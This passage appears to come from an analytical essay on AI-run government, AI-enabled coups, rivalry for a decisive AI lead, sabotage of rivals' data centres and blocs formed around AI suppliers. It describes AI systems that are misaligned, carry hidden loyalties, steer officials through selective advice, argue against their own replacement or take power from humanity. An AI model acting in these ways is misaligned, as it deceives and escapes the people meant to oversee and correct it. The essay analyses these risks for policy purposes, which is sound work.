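A referendum on AI rule would probably fail today in most places. A party that promised something close to it might still win office, because many electoral systems let parties take power with well under half the vote. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* reports that 28% of participants in a Global Dialogues survey agreed that an AI should override established rules or authorities if it calculates a better outcome.

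Electing an AI would not make the state AI-ruled as long as voters could remove it later. But people who choose an AI because they distrust politicians have a reason to put it beyond politicians' reach, since they gain little if a minister can switch it off whenever it cuts his district's funding. They might therefore demand a long fixed term, then a rule that only a large majority can dismiss it. Democracies have shielded central banks from ministers for similar reasons, but a central bank has human staff, and a legislature can rewrite its mandate. An AI government that had run everything for twenty years behind such protections would be much harder to remove.

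An autocrat can hand government work to AI without a public vote. He might use AI to replace officials he suspects of plotting, or trust an AI that offered him its services, as happens in one published scenario. He is far less likely to replace himself. The danger is that he removes, one at a time, everyone who could run the country if the system stopped obeying him.

### Seizure by a small group

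Coups have always needed people to cooperate. Suppose a general needs 20 commanders to move troops into the capital, and each has a 90% chance of obeying. If they decide independently, all 20 will obey only about 12% of the time. If one AI system loyal to the general controls all 20 units, he needs only that system's cooperation.

*AI-enabled coups* (April 2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, focuses on this change. They consider AI systems that surpass top human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence. They think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the companies or projects that build the most advanced AI. They also think such coups could happen in established democracies.

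They worry most about three things. An institution's leaders might make its AI workforce loyal only to them. Developers might build in a secret loyalty that is hard to detect, so that a system appeared to serve the army but served someone else. Or a few people might keep the most powerful systems for themselves and gain advantages in planning or persuasion that nobody else could match. A government that buys its systems abroad is exposed to the first two risks from people in other countries whom it doesn't know.

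*Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power* (Wiblin, 2025), an interview, describes three forms the takeover could take. Plotters might subvert an existing army that has come to rely on AI. A private group might build its own AI-controlled forces. Or an elected leader might use AI to dismantle the checks on his power without military force. The last form could take years and would look much like competitive delegation from outside, although someone would intend the result.

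After any of these, a person or a small group rules the state, not yet an AI. But the plotters could lose control of the AI at several points, beginning with the takeover itself, when they have few people to check it. On the other hand, a participant in the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups* noted that if an AI capable of taking a country does so on someone's orders and then hands that person the power, its designers have apparently succeeded in making it obey. That inference is reasonable but limited, because a misaligned system that still needed its human allies for electricity, money or legitimacy would also hand over the power.

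The risk would continue into peacetime. The new rulers would need to repair, update and eventually replace their system, and after a purge the system itself might be the only expert available. Succession would also be risky. Human courts and armies have customs, however bloody, for settling who follows a dead dictator. But if every police unit and ministry runs on a system loyal to one man, that system will have to decide whom to obey after he dies, or whether to obey anyone. He could name an heir in advance, but an heir whom the system will obey on his death has a motive to kill him, so he may well delay naming one.

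### Influence over officials

In the remaining route, a misaligned AI system gains power through the officials it advises, without anyone intending to give it power. Katzke and Futerman summarise the usual reasons for expecting such systems to seek influence. Developers may specify the wrong goals, or they may specify the right ones but train a system that has slightly different ones. Power is useful for so many purposes that a capable system might seek it whatever its goals.

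An adviser's influence depends on how much it controls what its boss knows. Under Aghion and Tirole's model, a minister who understands few of the options will usually accept the proposal in front of her. An AI system could steer her toward a particular outcome without lying, by describing one option more fully than another or raising a problem too late to act on. Over time it might also affect who holds office. Officials who follow good advice get good results and promotions, while those who keep rejecting it look obstructive. After ten years, most senior officials would be people who trusted the system, even if none of them had done anything improper.

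Some of this could happen without any person or AI system intending it. If a ministry scored its AI systems by how often officials accepted their recommendations, developers would end up with persuasive systems, whether or not persuasion served the country. This misalignment would leave officials as dependent on the systems as a deliberate effort would.

A second system from another supplier might expose the slant, since two advisers with different flaws will disagree. It would help less if both suppliers had used similar data and methods. Someone would also still have to decide which adviser was right, and a long period of delegation erodes the knowledge needed to do that.

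### Reasons to doubt all this

The best-developed sceptical position comes from *AI as Normal Technology*, by the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025). They argue that AI may transform society, as electricity and the internet did, but that it is not a separate species or a potential superintelligence. They offer this view as a description of AI today, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation for how to treat it.

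Narayanan and Kapoor base much of their case on the delay between an invention and its effects. Researchers produce a new method, companies turn it into products, and people and organisations slowly rearrange their work around those products. A model can do very well on a test long before anyone has built something useful with it. Where errors are dangerous, they argue, organisations and regulators hold adoption decades behind what the technology can do. In a May 2025 essay, they added that no threshold of capability will lead to sudden effects. According to a summary by Aalborg University, which assigns the original essay to students of AI policy, one of its conclusions is that existing institutions are enough to keep people in control.

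If they are right, a coup by AI is unlikely for a long time, because no army will have handed its weapons to a single system. Hidden influence would also be limited, since officials would keep doing most of the important work. Under competitive delegation, however, slow adoption gives a country more time but doesn't by itself change where it ends up, because Kulveit and colleagues already assume a gradual process with no sudden jump in capability. The outcome would depend on whether governments use the time to keep their staff and skills. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to the essay, makes the related criticism that gradual effects at first wouldn't show that AI resembles earlier technologies.

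The speed limits are also weaker for governments than for companies. A hospital that wants to automate diagnosis needs a regulator's permission, but a cabinet can order its own ministries to adopt AI, as the UAE's cabinet has done with a two-year deadline. Even in war, where errors can kill, armed forces were using AI to help choose targets by early 2024. Officers still approved those strikes, so this doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor, but a lag of decades seems too long for armies.

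Another objection is that rulers like power and won't give it away. This is a strong reason to doubt that an autocrat would openly choose AI rule, and it has some force against competitive delegation too. In the delegation game, a ruler who would lose his life as well as his state might count a rebellious system as a loss of 100, not 20. He would then hold back at any risk above 1%, and even leaders who wrongly believed the risk was 2% would keep human approval. But if a ruler expects a coup next month and a loyal AI guard is worth 10 to him, he will accept a risk of up to 10%. Self-interest therefore protects secure governments best, and insecure ones are more likely to take the risk. It offers little protection against a seizure, where the plotters hope to gain power, or against influence that rulers don't notice.

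Constitutions are a more direct obstacle to openly choosing AI rule than to competitive delegation or seizure. Albania's Constitutional Court has written that a technological tool cannot take over powers that belong to public bodies, and a country with a similar rule would have to amend its constitution before an AI could legally govern. Such a rule would do little to prevent competitive delegation, in which officials keep all their legal powers but lose the ability to use them. It could stop a seizure only if judges, police and soldiers were willing to enforce it, and AI might replace them.

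Bureaucracies may be the best brake on competitive delegation, at least at first. Unions resist job cuts, procurement takes years, and departments can't read each other's data. A plotter would also struggle to take over a state whose 40 ministries ran 15 incompatible systems. This is one reason *AI-enabled coups* recommends buying critical systems from several independent suppliers. Having several suppliers would also make it easier for a government to replace any one of them.

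But a bureaucracy that is slow to adopt a system is also slow to abandon it. The United States tax agency spent decades trying to replace the 1960s software that held its main records on individual taxpayers, even though almost everyone involved wanted it gone. An AI system might be harder still to remove because, unlike that software, it could argue against its own replacement.

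## Would one AI system dominate, or would several stay in balance?

Several AI-ruled states might not coexist for long. If one state's system could overpower the rest, the world would become unipolar. This could also happen earlier, while human governments were still racing to build the strongest AI. The outcome would depend on how far ahead the leader was, how quickly it could turn that lead into weapons or wealth, and what its rivals did in the meantime.

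### What a decisive lead requires

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom calls a strategic advantage decisive only if it is enough for complete world domination. Wu notes that the United States did not gain control of the world even though it built the first atomic bombs.

Bostrom thought an AI might do better. Large human organisations waste effort because members pursue their own interests, and some members leak secrets, whereas the parts of an AI system could all work towards one goal. Even a rival that discovered the leader's methods would need time to adopt them. Wu replies that the leader could run into diminishing returns, and that rivals need only enough strength to resist, which usually takes less time to build than the strength to conquer. Discoveries also take time to become weapons. Hahn and Strassmann split the uranium atom in 1938, but the United States first tested an atomic bomb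 in July 1945, and by then several other countries had started their own projects.

In *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein reduce this dispute to three lengths of time. The lag is how far the second AI system trails the leader. The attack time is how long the leader needs to prepare and carry out an attack that permanently disempowers its rival. The defence time is how long the rival needs to make itself safe. One power results if

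attack time < lag + defence time

A rival that is 15 days behind the leading AI system and needs 3 days to defend itself is safe on day 18. An attack by the leader that takes 10 days succeeds, and one that takes 30 days comes too late. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein calculate that the chance of ending up with one power is about 0.3% if the lag averages 15 days, the defense 3 days and the attack 30 days, each with a standard deviation of three days or less. With a lag of 60 days and an attack time of 6, the chance is close to 100%. These extreme results depend on knowing the times precisely. If the standard deviation of the lag and the attack time is 15 days instead of three, the 0.3% becomes about 29%, and nobody can predict these times to within 15 days.

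In the basic model, the leader and its rival take the same time to become capable once they start, so the speed at which AI systems improve themselves does not directly affect the comparison. Speed still matters indirectly, since a system that improves faster can probably plan an attack faster. It would matter directly if the leader improved faster than its rival.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively expect attack to be quicker than defence, which would favour one power. Their evidence comes from computer security, where an attacker needs only one flaw the defender has missed. But they add that the advantage may pass to defenders who invest enough to find nearly all the flaws, and cheap AI labour might make that affordable.

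The number of rivals also matters, because the leader has to defeat all of them. Nine states have nuclear weapons. If one of them had a 90% chance of disarming each of the other eight, and these chances were independent, it would have only a 43% chance of disarming them all. The real figure could be higher, because one invention, such as a way to track submarines, might work against several rivals at once.

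### From months to power

If capability doubles every D months and the leader is L months ahead, the leader's system is 2^(L/D) times as capable as its rival's. With a doubling time of four months, a four-month lead makes the leader's system twice as capable, and a twelve-month lead makes it eight times as capable.

The same lead becomes more valuable if progress speeds up. Suppose the leader's system begins to improve itself and doubles in capability every month. By the time a rival reaches that point four months later, the leader's system has doubled four times and is 16 times as capable. If progress slows to one doubling every two years, even a twelve-month lead makes the leader only about 1.4 times as capable as its rival.

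None of these ratios measures relative power. The quantity that doubles is usually a technical measure, such as the length of task a system can complete, and a system that can manage eight-hour tasks is not eight times as strong as one that can manage one-hour tasks. If disabling a rival's missiles is a month-long task, neither system can do it, but if it takes five hours, only the first can. Power also depends on how many copies of a system a state can run, and a state with a weaker system but ten times as many chips can run far more.

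Nuclear weapons make the ratio even less informative, because a country that can destroy ten of its enemy's cities can deter that enemy without an equal arsenal. Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage only if it brought a sudden leap in military capability and undermined nuclear retaliation. If the improvement were gradual, other states could keep up or intervene.

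Whether one AI system dominates may depend most on how long it takes to build things. A leader twelve months ahead might have an AI that designs a new kind of drone in one month, but factories that need two years to make enough of them. It would be ready to attack after 25 months. A rival that catches up to the leader's current level in twelve months and needs three more to prepare a defence would be safe after 15, so both powers would survive. If the leader could win with a cyberattack that took one month to prepare, a lead of four months would be plenty.

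### How large are the leads today?

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In data up to December 2025, every leading model on this index since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

The leading American companies are much closer together. In Epoch AI's scores from spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had 159.4, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 156.6, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 156.2 and Meta's Muse Spark 155.1. The margins of error overlap so much that the order is uncertain. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, had 151.6.

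Kimi K2.6 is also an open-weight model, so anyone can download and run it. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) reported that the best open models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January, slightly more than the three months Epoch AI had found the previous October. The average gap was 8 points. The best score has risen by about 15 points a year since 2024, so 8 points ought to be about six months of progress.

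*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, gives one likely reason for the mismatch. Companies release models at intervals, so there is rarely an earlier leading model with exactly the same score to count from. An analyst can count from the next model above or below that score, or fit a smooth trend, and each method gives a different number of months.

The gap looks much smaller in percentages. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) concluded that the gap between the top American and Chinese models had almost closed, and The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) puts it at 2.7%. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports that in October Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 3% on a test called LiveBench, down from about 15% earlier in the year. DeepSeek's best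 model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's scored 83.4, but only three of the top 15 models were Chinese.

Yet Inc. Russia reports that in April the American standards institute NIST judged another DeepSeek model to be about eight months behind. Both kinds of figure can be right, because two AI models may score nearly the same on an easy test even if one is months ahead. Months are the more useful unit here because they can stand in for the lag in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model.

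The most recent figures suggest that the gap is not closing. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites an Epoch AI estimate that the Chinese model GLM 5.3 is six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. It warns that the gap could reach nine months because the United States has made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips elsewhere in Asia, and because American companies have tightened their defences against distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that they owe their progress to distillation. If the article is right, access to chips and to rivals' work affects the gap at least as much as talent does.

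With a four-month doubling time, a seven-month lead amounts to a factor of about 3.4. Seven months would probably be long enough for a decisive cyberattack, if one were possible and quick to prepare, but far too short for a plan that depended on building new factories. These figures cover only models that outsiders can test. A company or government may have a stronger system that it keeps to itself, and general tests don't measure military strength.

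### Winning by growth alone

A leader might come to dominate without attacking anyone. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers what would happen if AI could do all mental and physical work. A country could then spend its output on more AI systems and robots, which would produce more output, so its growth rate would keep rising. Forethought, a research organisation, illustrates this with the formula

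Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k·Y₀·t)

where Y₀ is a country's output at the start, t is time and k is a constant. Take two countries that don't trade, one with an output of 2 and the other with an output of 1, and set k at 0.01 per year. After 40 years, the larger country produces 10 and the smaller about 1.7, so a twofold lead has become sixfold. After 49 years, the larger country produces 100 and the smaller about 2. At year 50 the formula gives the larger country infinite output, so some physical limit would have to stop it first.

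Trade makes this much harder for a single country. The United States has about a quarter of world output, and if it stopped trading with other countries, they could trade with each other and outgrow it. A country or trading bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to begin with. Forethought thinks the United States could reach that share through its lead in AI. Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a similar increase would take the United States to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

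No country can make everything it needs, especially advanced chips, so cutting off trade would also hurt the leader. Forethought doesn't think this loss would stop a determined leader, because an economy that doubled every year would soon make up for it.

Copying would make it harder for a leading country to outgrow the rest. China and Japan grew quickly in the last century by adopting technologies that other countries had developed. If the leader sells access to its AI, customers can train their own systems on the answers, and if it sells robots, customers can take them apart. Most of the world's factories and workers are also outside the United States. American companies would compete to sell AI labour to, say, a German manufacturer, and the new robots would then come from German factories. Forethought concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest, but only through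 a large and well-coordinated effort to prevent copying.

A democracy would struggle to make that effort, because its companies would lose sales and many voters would object. An AI-ruled state might not, because if one system ran the ministries and most of the economy, it could block every sale that helped a rival. A world of AI-ruled states could therefore be less stable than today's, even if the gaps between countries were the same.

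A commenter on the forum version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* thinks copying would be a smaller problem than Forethought fears. Once AI systems did all the research inside a data centre, no human would know the important secrets and no human spy could get in. The commenter concludes that even a small country could outgrow the world if nobody attacked it or imposed a severe embargo and it had a long enough head start, certainly one of years and perhaps one of months. The commenter overlooks the robots, which customers could still take apart to copy them. The argument also works only if the country's software lead lasts until it has built the industry to use it. If software progress levelled off early and the factories took another ten years, the rest of the world would have time to catch up.

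All of this depends on growth that keeps accelerating, which Forethought admits most economists don't expect. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) also lists the possibility that bottlenecks slow AI progress and competitors soon catch up.

### Stopping the leader by sabotage

Forethought deliberately leaves out military intervention, but rivals might not wait for decades while one country outgrew them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that rivals would sabotage that country's AI first. It calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

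A state that rushes to build superintelligence threatens its rivals whether or not it keeps control of the AI. If it keeps control, it may gain what Hendrycks and colleagues call a strategic monopoly, an advantage that upsets the nuclear balance and leaves other states at its mercy. If it loses control, the AI endangers everyone. Rivals therefore have a reason to sabotage the project, and a state that expects sabotage has less reason to start.

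The threat has several steps. Spies first read a developer's messages. Insiders or hackers then quietly corrupt the training data or make chips fail more often, much as the Stuxnet worm sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme. If that isn't enough, a state can openly launch cyberattacks on the cooling systems or power plants that a data centre relies on. The next step is to use bombs or missiles, and the last is to threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. They also think defence is impractical, because an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build, the total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars, and insiders could still sabotage it.

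"Superintelligence Strategy" claims that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) already describes relations between the AI superpowers. MAIM works only if rivals can detect a dangerous project in time and damage it, and everyone knows they are willing to. To keep it stable, the paper recommends agreeing in advance what each step of escalation means, building data centres far from cities, and keeping advanced chips away from reckless governments and terrorists. It also calls for inspections, perhaps by AI systems that would report only whether a site was building a forbidden model.

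Detection may be the weakest part of the plan. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, a forum post, notes that after a defector exposed the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme, foreign inspections took two years to begin, more than three times the average American lead over China in AI. Hendrycks and colleagues can answer that a giant data centre is easy to see from space and that governments could track the chips inside it. But satellite photographs don't show what the chips are doing. If a more advanced AI also makes its owner harder to hack, as the commenter on Forethought's essay believes, rivals would have to strike early, when they have the least evidence.

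Red lines are also much harder to draw for AI than for nuclear weapons. Everyone can recognise a nuclear attack, but AI improves in small steps, and no single step clearly justifies an attack. Policymakers don't agree on how to judge a lead either. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States needed to be before it could safely slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. Beijing is unlikely to know what American lead it would find threatening. Inspections would help establish the facts, but governments would still need to agree on a limit.

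Having more rivals strengthens the threat to disable any bid for dominance, but it also makes mistaken attacks more likely. Suppose five rivals each have a 50% chance of spotting and disabling a real bid. If they act independently, the bid has about a 3% chance of getting past all five. But if each rival also has a 5% chance every year of mistaking ordinary AI work for such a bid and attacking it, the chance of at least one needless attack is about 23% a year.

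Such an attack might start a war. Katzke and Futerman argue that a government could judge a limited strike on data centres less dangerous than letting a rival finish superintelligence, because nuclear retaliation would not be certain. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that better cyberweapons and remote data centres would keep the damage small. States don't always act on such fears. The United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but held back. Superintelligence might provoke a stronger response, however, because it could allow a rival to disarm the United States, which a few Chinese bombs could not have done.

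Sabotage may also only delay the leader. If a state is seven months ahead and an attack sets it back three months, it still leads by four. Its rivals would have to keep attacking, catch up or negotiate. Hendrycks and colleagues accept part of this, since they don't expect the standoff to last for decades and see it as an incentive to agree on inspections.

MAIM would be especially dangerous between AI-ruled states. Hendrycks and colleagues want to spare data centres that only run everyday services, but in an AI-ruled state, the same data centre might be used to train new models, pay pensions and command the army. Disabling it would bring down the government, so the ruling system might treat sabotage as an attempt to destroy the state.

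### Published odds

Bostrom judges that a singleton is more likely than not, but he sets no deadline, so several powers could coexist for centuries without proving him wrong. As an example, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein put the chance of a single power at at least 92% for someone who expects the lag to last months, attack and defence to take days, and defence to take about half as long as attack.

*Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* gives one author's estimates of how likely each outcome is. The author thinks there is a two-thirds chance that the leading AI project will try to dominate and a one-third chance that it will aim for a multipolar outcome. The author gives an attempt to dominate only a one-in-four chance of avoiding catastrophe, in which humanity is destroyed or loses power, because such an attempt involves secrecy and haste. The multipolar route is given a three-in-four chance.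 Multiplying these figures gives about 17% for a unipolar world, 25% for a multipolar one and 58% for catastrophe. The author also thinks it very likely that someone will eventually build superintelligence, and gives even odds that it will exist by the end of 2031.

The result depends heavily on guesses that nobody can check. If an attempt to dominate had a 50% chance of avoiding catastrophe, the probability of a unipolar outcome would rise to 33%, making it more likely than a multipolar one, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 58% to 42%. A commenter objected that the post seemed to assume a country could use superintelligence to dominate its rivals before the AI became a danger to everyone. The author replied that an AI takeover during the race was the most likely outcome, as the 58% estimate for catastrophe implies.

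The 25% is not the chance that several AI rulers would keep each other in balance. In one of the post's multipolar stories, the nuclear powers jointly build a single superintelligence that serves all their governments, which Bostrom might well call a singleton. The author also counts any world in which AI systems have taken power from humanity as a catastrophe, whether one system rules it or several. Some futures with several AI rulers are therefore in the 58%, and the post doesn't estimate how many.

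## How would countries sort into blocs around a few AI systems?

Even if no single system came to dominate, the world would probably have far fewer AI rulers than countries, because few countries can build a leading system. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations counts 40 notable models from the United States in 2024, 15 from China and three from Europe. By May 2025, the United States had about 75% of the world's computing power in clusters of AI chips, and China had 15%. If AI came to rule the other 190 or so countries, most would use systems built elsewhere.

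The number of blocs depends on whether we count companies or the governments that can give them orders. One state might rent AI from Google and another from OpenAI, but Washington could give orders to both companies. Segal thinks the Chinese Communist Party is clearly in command of China's AI companies, while the United States has not settled who is in charge. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute with the company over surveillance and autonomous weapons, even though American forces were using its Claude model in operations against Iran. So half a dozen blocs in calm times might become two in a crisis.

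Chatham House, a British think tank, expects AI to become less concentrated because governments increasingly fear depending on foreign technology and defence spending is helping smaller AI industries to grow. If investors lost faith in the leading developers, attention might also move to cheaper open models that are good enough for most purposes. Last year's model is good enough for some government work, such as renewing driving licences, but a ministry may need the best model available to stop a cyberattack by someone who is using it.

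### What ties a state to its supplier

A supplier can withdraw an AI system, make it worse, monitor its use, or influence its users' decisions. How soon a state that relies on the supplier would be harmed depends on what the supplier provides.

| Tie | What the supplier could do | When it would hurt | How the user could protect itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud computing | Cut it off, slow it down or read what passes through it | Within hours | Keep enough machines at home for essential services |
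| Model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | Block access to them, or train in a bias or hidden loyalty | Within hours if rented; a bias could do harm at any time | Hold a copy at home and test it |
| Updates | Stop them, or send one that changes how the system behaves | Over months, or at once if an update is harmful | Test each update and keep the old version |
| Chips | Refuse to sell more | Over years, as old chips fail | Hold spares and buy from several countries |
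| Trained staff | Teach them only its own products | When the state tries to switch | Train people at home on several systems |
| Stored data | Read it, or make it expensive to move | When the state tries to switch | Keep it at home in a format other systems can read |

A supplier can withdraw a model quickly, as Anthropic's customers found in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government ordered the company on 12 June to block all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for everyone. *Claude Fable 5 is back online, the US lifts controls* (John, 2026) reports that it did so because it could not sort users by nationality in real time, and that access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after 18 days. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends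 Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

The damage was limited because Anthropic's older models kept working. A state with no fallback would fare much worse. Suppose it could pay pensions by hand for 30 days but needed 200 days to move to another supplier. It could get through an 18-day stoppage, but a supplier willing to withhold service for more than 30 days could demand major concessions. The order in June was not aimed at any one country, but governments can direct such pressure at a single country. The United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for about a week in March 2025, during a dispute over peace talks.

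Chips give a supplier slower leverage. If a state's chips last five years and it replaces a fifth of them each year, it would still have 60% of its computing power two years after an embargo began. But the seller's government may keep some control over chips already exported. An American rule of November 2026 can require a new authorisation for chips in a foreign data centre if the centre starts selling large amounts of computing power to companies from China and certain other countries, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at the equivalent of about 750 Nvidia H100s, a small number for a data centre. An owner that ignored the rule would still have working chips but might not be able to buy more.

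A user could fairly easily notice if a supplier made the whole system worse. If a model normally passes about 380 of a ministry's 400 test tasks, a fall to 360 would be far too large to blame on chance. But a supplier could instead make the system recommend slightly worse terms only when it advised on trade talks with the supplier's own country. General tests would miss that, and even a careful negotiator might put the result down to bad luck.

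Staff training can also make leaving a supplier much harder. In the UAE, nine companies, including Microsoft, Google Cloud, Oracle and Amazon Web Services, will help train the 80,000 federal employees, according to WAM's *In presence of Mansour bin Zayed, UAE government launches partnerships* (2026). These companies have an obvious reason to teach their own products. Zawya's *UAE Government announces strategic knowledge partnership with Mohamed bin Zayed University* reports that the government has also brought in a domestic university. The university could teach skills that don't depend on one supplier.

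### Renting, hosting or building

A state that rents a closed model gets the best system on the market without building anything, but the supplier keeps all of these powers. Albania's Diella began this way, on OpenAI's language models. According to Gulf News headlines, the emirate of Abu Dhabi has launched what it calls the world's first "AI-native government initiative" with OpenAI, and is making its government rules readable by AI. If Abu Dhabi owns the machine-readable rules and any model can use them, it could change suppliers more easily. If the rules work well only with OpenAI's models, leaving would mean redoing much of the work.

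A state can instead download an open-weight model and run it at home. The developer then can't switch the model off or read what officials type into it. But the developer can still stop publishing new versions, and any bias or hidden loyalty in the weights comes with the download. The state also needs its own computers and engineers, and it has to accept a model some months behind the best. A state can also adapt the model it downloads, as Singapore has done. In November 2025 its national AI programme released a version of SEA-LION, its language model for South-East Asian languages, built on Qwen, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

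Building a model from scratch gives a state the most control over what goes into it. The UAE built Falcon this way. Smaller countries can pool their efforts. In February 2025, about 20 European universities, companies and computing centres began OpenEuroLLM with a budget of €37.4 million. By comparison, Chatham House puts investment by the large American cloud companies at more than $300 billion in 2025, although most of that went on data centres rather than any one model. Builders still depend on whoever sells them chips. Members of a pool also depend on each other, and would have to agree on who could change the model or cut off a member in a dispute.

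The UAE is using all three approaches at once. Its federal platform, FedAI, has 17 partners, and government bodies will be able to run open models on sovereign infrastructure, according to WAM. Five of the partners are American (Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Oracle and IBM), one is Canadian (Cohere), most of the others are Emirati, and none is Chinese. The Emirati partners aren't necessarily independent of the United States. Microsoft, for example, invested $1.5 billion in one of them, G42, in 2024.

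Five American partners protect the UAE well against trouble at one company, but not against the American government. If each partner independently had a 10% chance of pulling out within ten years for its own reasons, the chance of all five doing so would be 1 in 100,000. A 1% chance of an American order covering all five would be a thousand times larger. A single Chinese or European supplier might therefore protect the UAE more than a sixth American one, even if its models were worse.

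The UAE aims to run at least 90% of its agentic systems on secure government infrastructure, which should make it harder for outsiders to read its data. This protects it less against a foreign supplier withdrawing its model, because a closed model in a government data centre may still need a licence and updates from abroad. Like the 50% target for services, the 90% target also counts minor and vital work equally, so the UAE could meet it even if the system that made every federal payment ran elsewhere.

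### What the United States offers

The United States is trying to get other countries to use its technology. The American SI Exports Program (SI stands for "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI) offers foreign buyers packages of hardware, data systems, models, security and applications. Chinese companies can't take part, and the rules exclude Chinese technology from every key layer, according to Mondaq's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals For American AI Exports Program* (2026). The company behind the model must be at least 51% American-owned. A government that bought a full package would depend on American suppliers, or on companies they had chosen, for almost everything.

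President Trump ordered the AI exports programme in July 2025, and on 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department named the first 33 groups of companies. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) reports that American diplomats will offer the groups' packages from a "menu" and that the groups will get faster export reviews and priority referrals for federal financing. But being chosen doesn't bring a contract, as *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* (Free Press Journal) points out, and only 19 companies lead the 33 groups. After 16 months, the programme had produced no announced sale to a foreign government. *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) warns that it could end up approving deals that companies would have pursued anyway.

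Pax Silica, which the United States launched in December 2025, is a group of countries that supply chips, minerals, energy or money for AI. It had 24 signatories by about September 2026, but its declaration does not appear to be binding like a treaty, according to Mondaq's *A Pax Silica Cheat Sheet For Business Cocktails And Other Occasions*. In June, a statement on the opportunities of AI drew 35 signatories. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) describes them as countries, but ABC Color's *La alianza de EE.UU. para suministros de IA frente a China crece* (2026) says they included industry representatives.

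Ten members signed a further declaration in San Francisco on 15 November. They agreed on which technologies and infrastructure to protect and resolved to set up working groups, five of which are still only proposals, according to Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). Pax Silica is not yet an AI bloc in the sense used here, because a country can help secure the chip supply without running its ministries on an American model.

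Members don't get unrestricted access to American technology either. The day after Singapore and the UAE signed the San Francisco declaration, the Commerce Department released its new chip rule, which requires licences for advanced chips going to either country. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes exceptions for certain American-linked buyers in Singapore and for preapproved companies in the UAE. Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies* reports that Israel signed too, and that the head of its AI directorate said true technological sovereignty comes from deep alliances. Yet under the same rule, chip designers based in Israel can't qualify for the "authorised" status open to designers in many other allied countries, and they face immediate disruption unless they have separate approval.

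Still, some of these countries have leverage. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan, which takes part in Pax Silica but hasn't signed it, makes most of those chips. Washington would have to be more careful about cutting off the Netherlands or Taiwan than Albania, which has nothing comparable to withhold.

### What China offers

China also has an international organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) lists Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil and Ethiopia among the members and describes WAICO as a way to shape the governance of technology outside the United Nations system. UN Secretary-General António Guterres nevertheless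 attended the signing. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes him as saying that every nation needs a seat at the table.

WAICO's founding agreement commits it to making AI beneficial, safe and fair, but no reported term requires members to buy Chinese systems. President Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 AI training places over five years, while the UAE plans to train 16 times as many officials. InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026) reports that Xi also wants to work with the African Union, the Arab League and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. By late 2026, WAICO had members, a headquarters and promises, but no known record of supplying AI to governments.

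China's open models probably do more to spread its technology, because a country can download one without joining anything or telling anyone. For the same reason, they give China little control over other states. If 40 governments ran copies of Kimi K2.6 on their own machines, Moonshot could not cut any of them off. They would form an AI bloc by using the same system, but it would have no obvious leader. China could gain more lasting influence by selling the hardware as well. At the conference where Xi spoke, Huawei showed the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, which links many of its chips to train large models. A country that built a national data centre around it would probably go back to Huawei for repairs and expansion.

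### Buying from both sides

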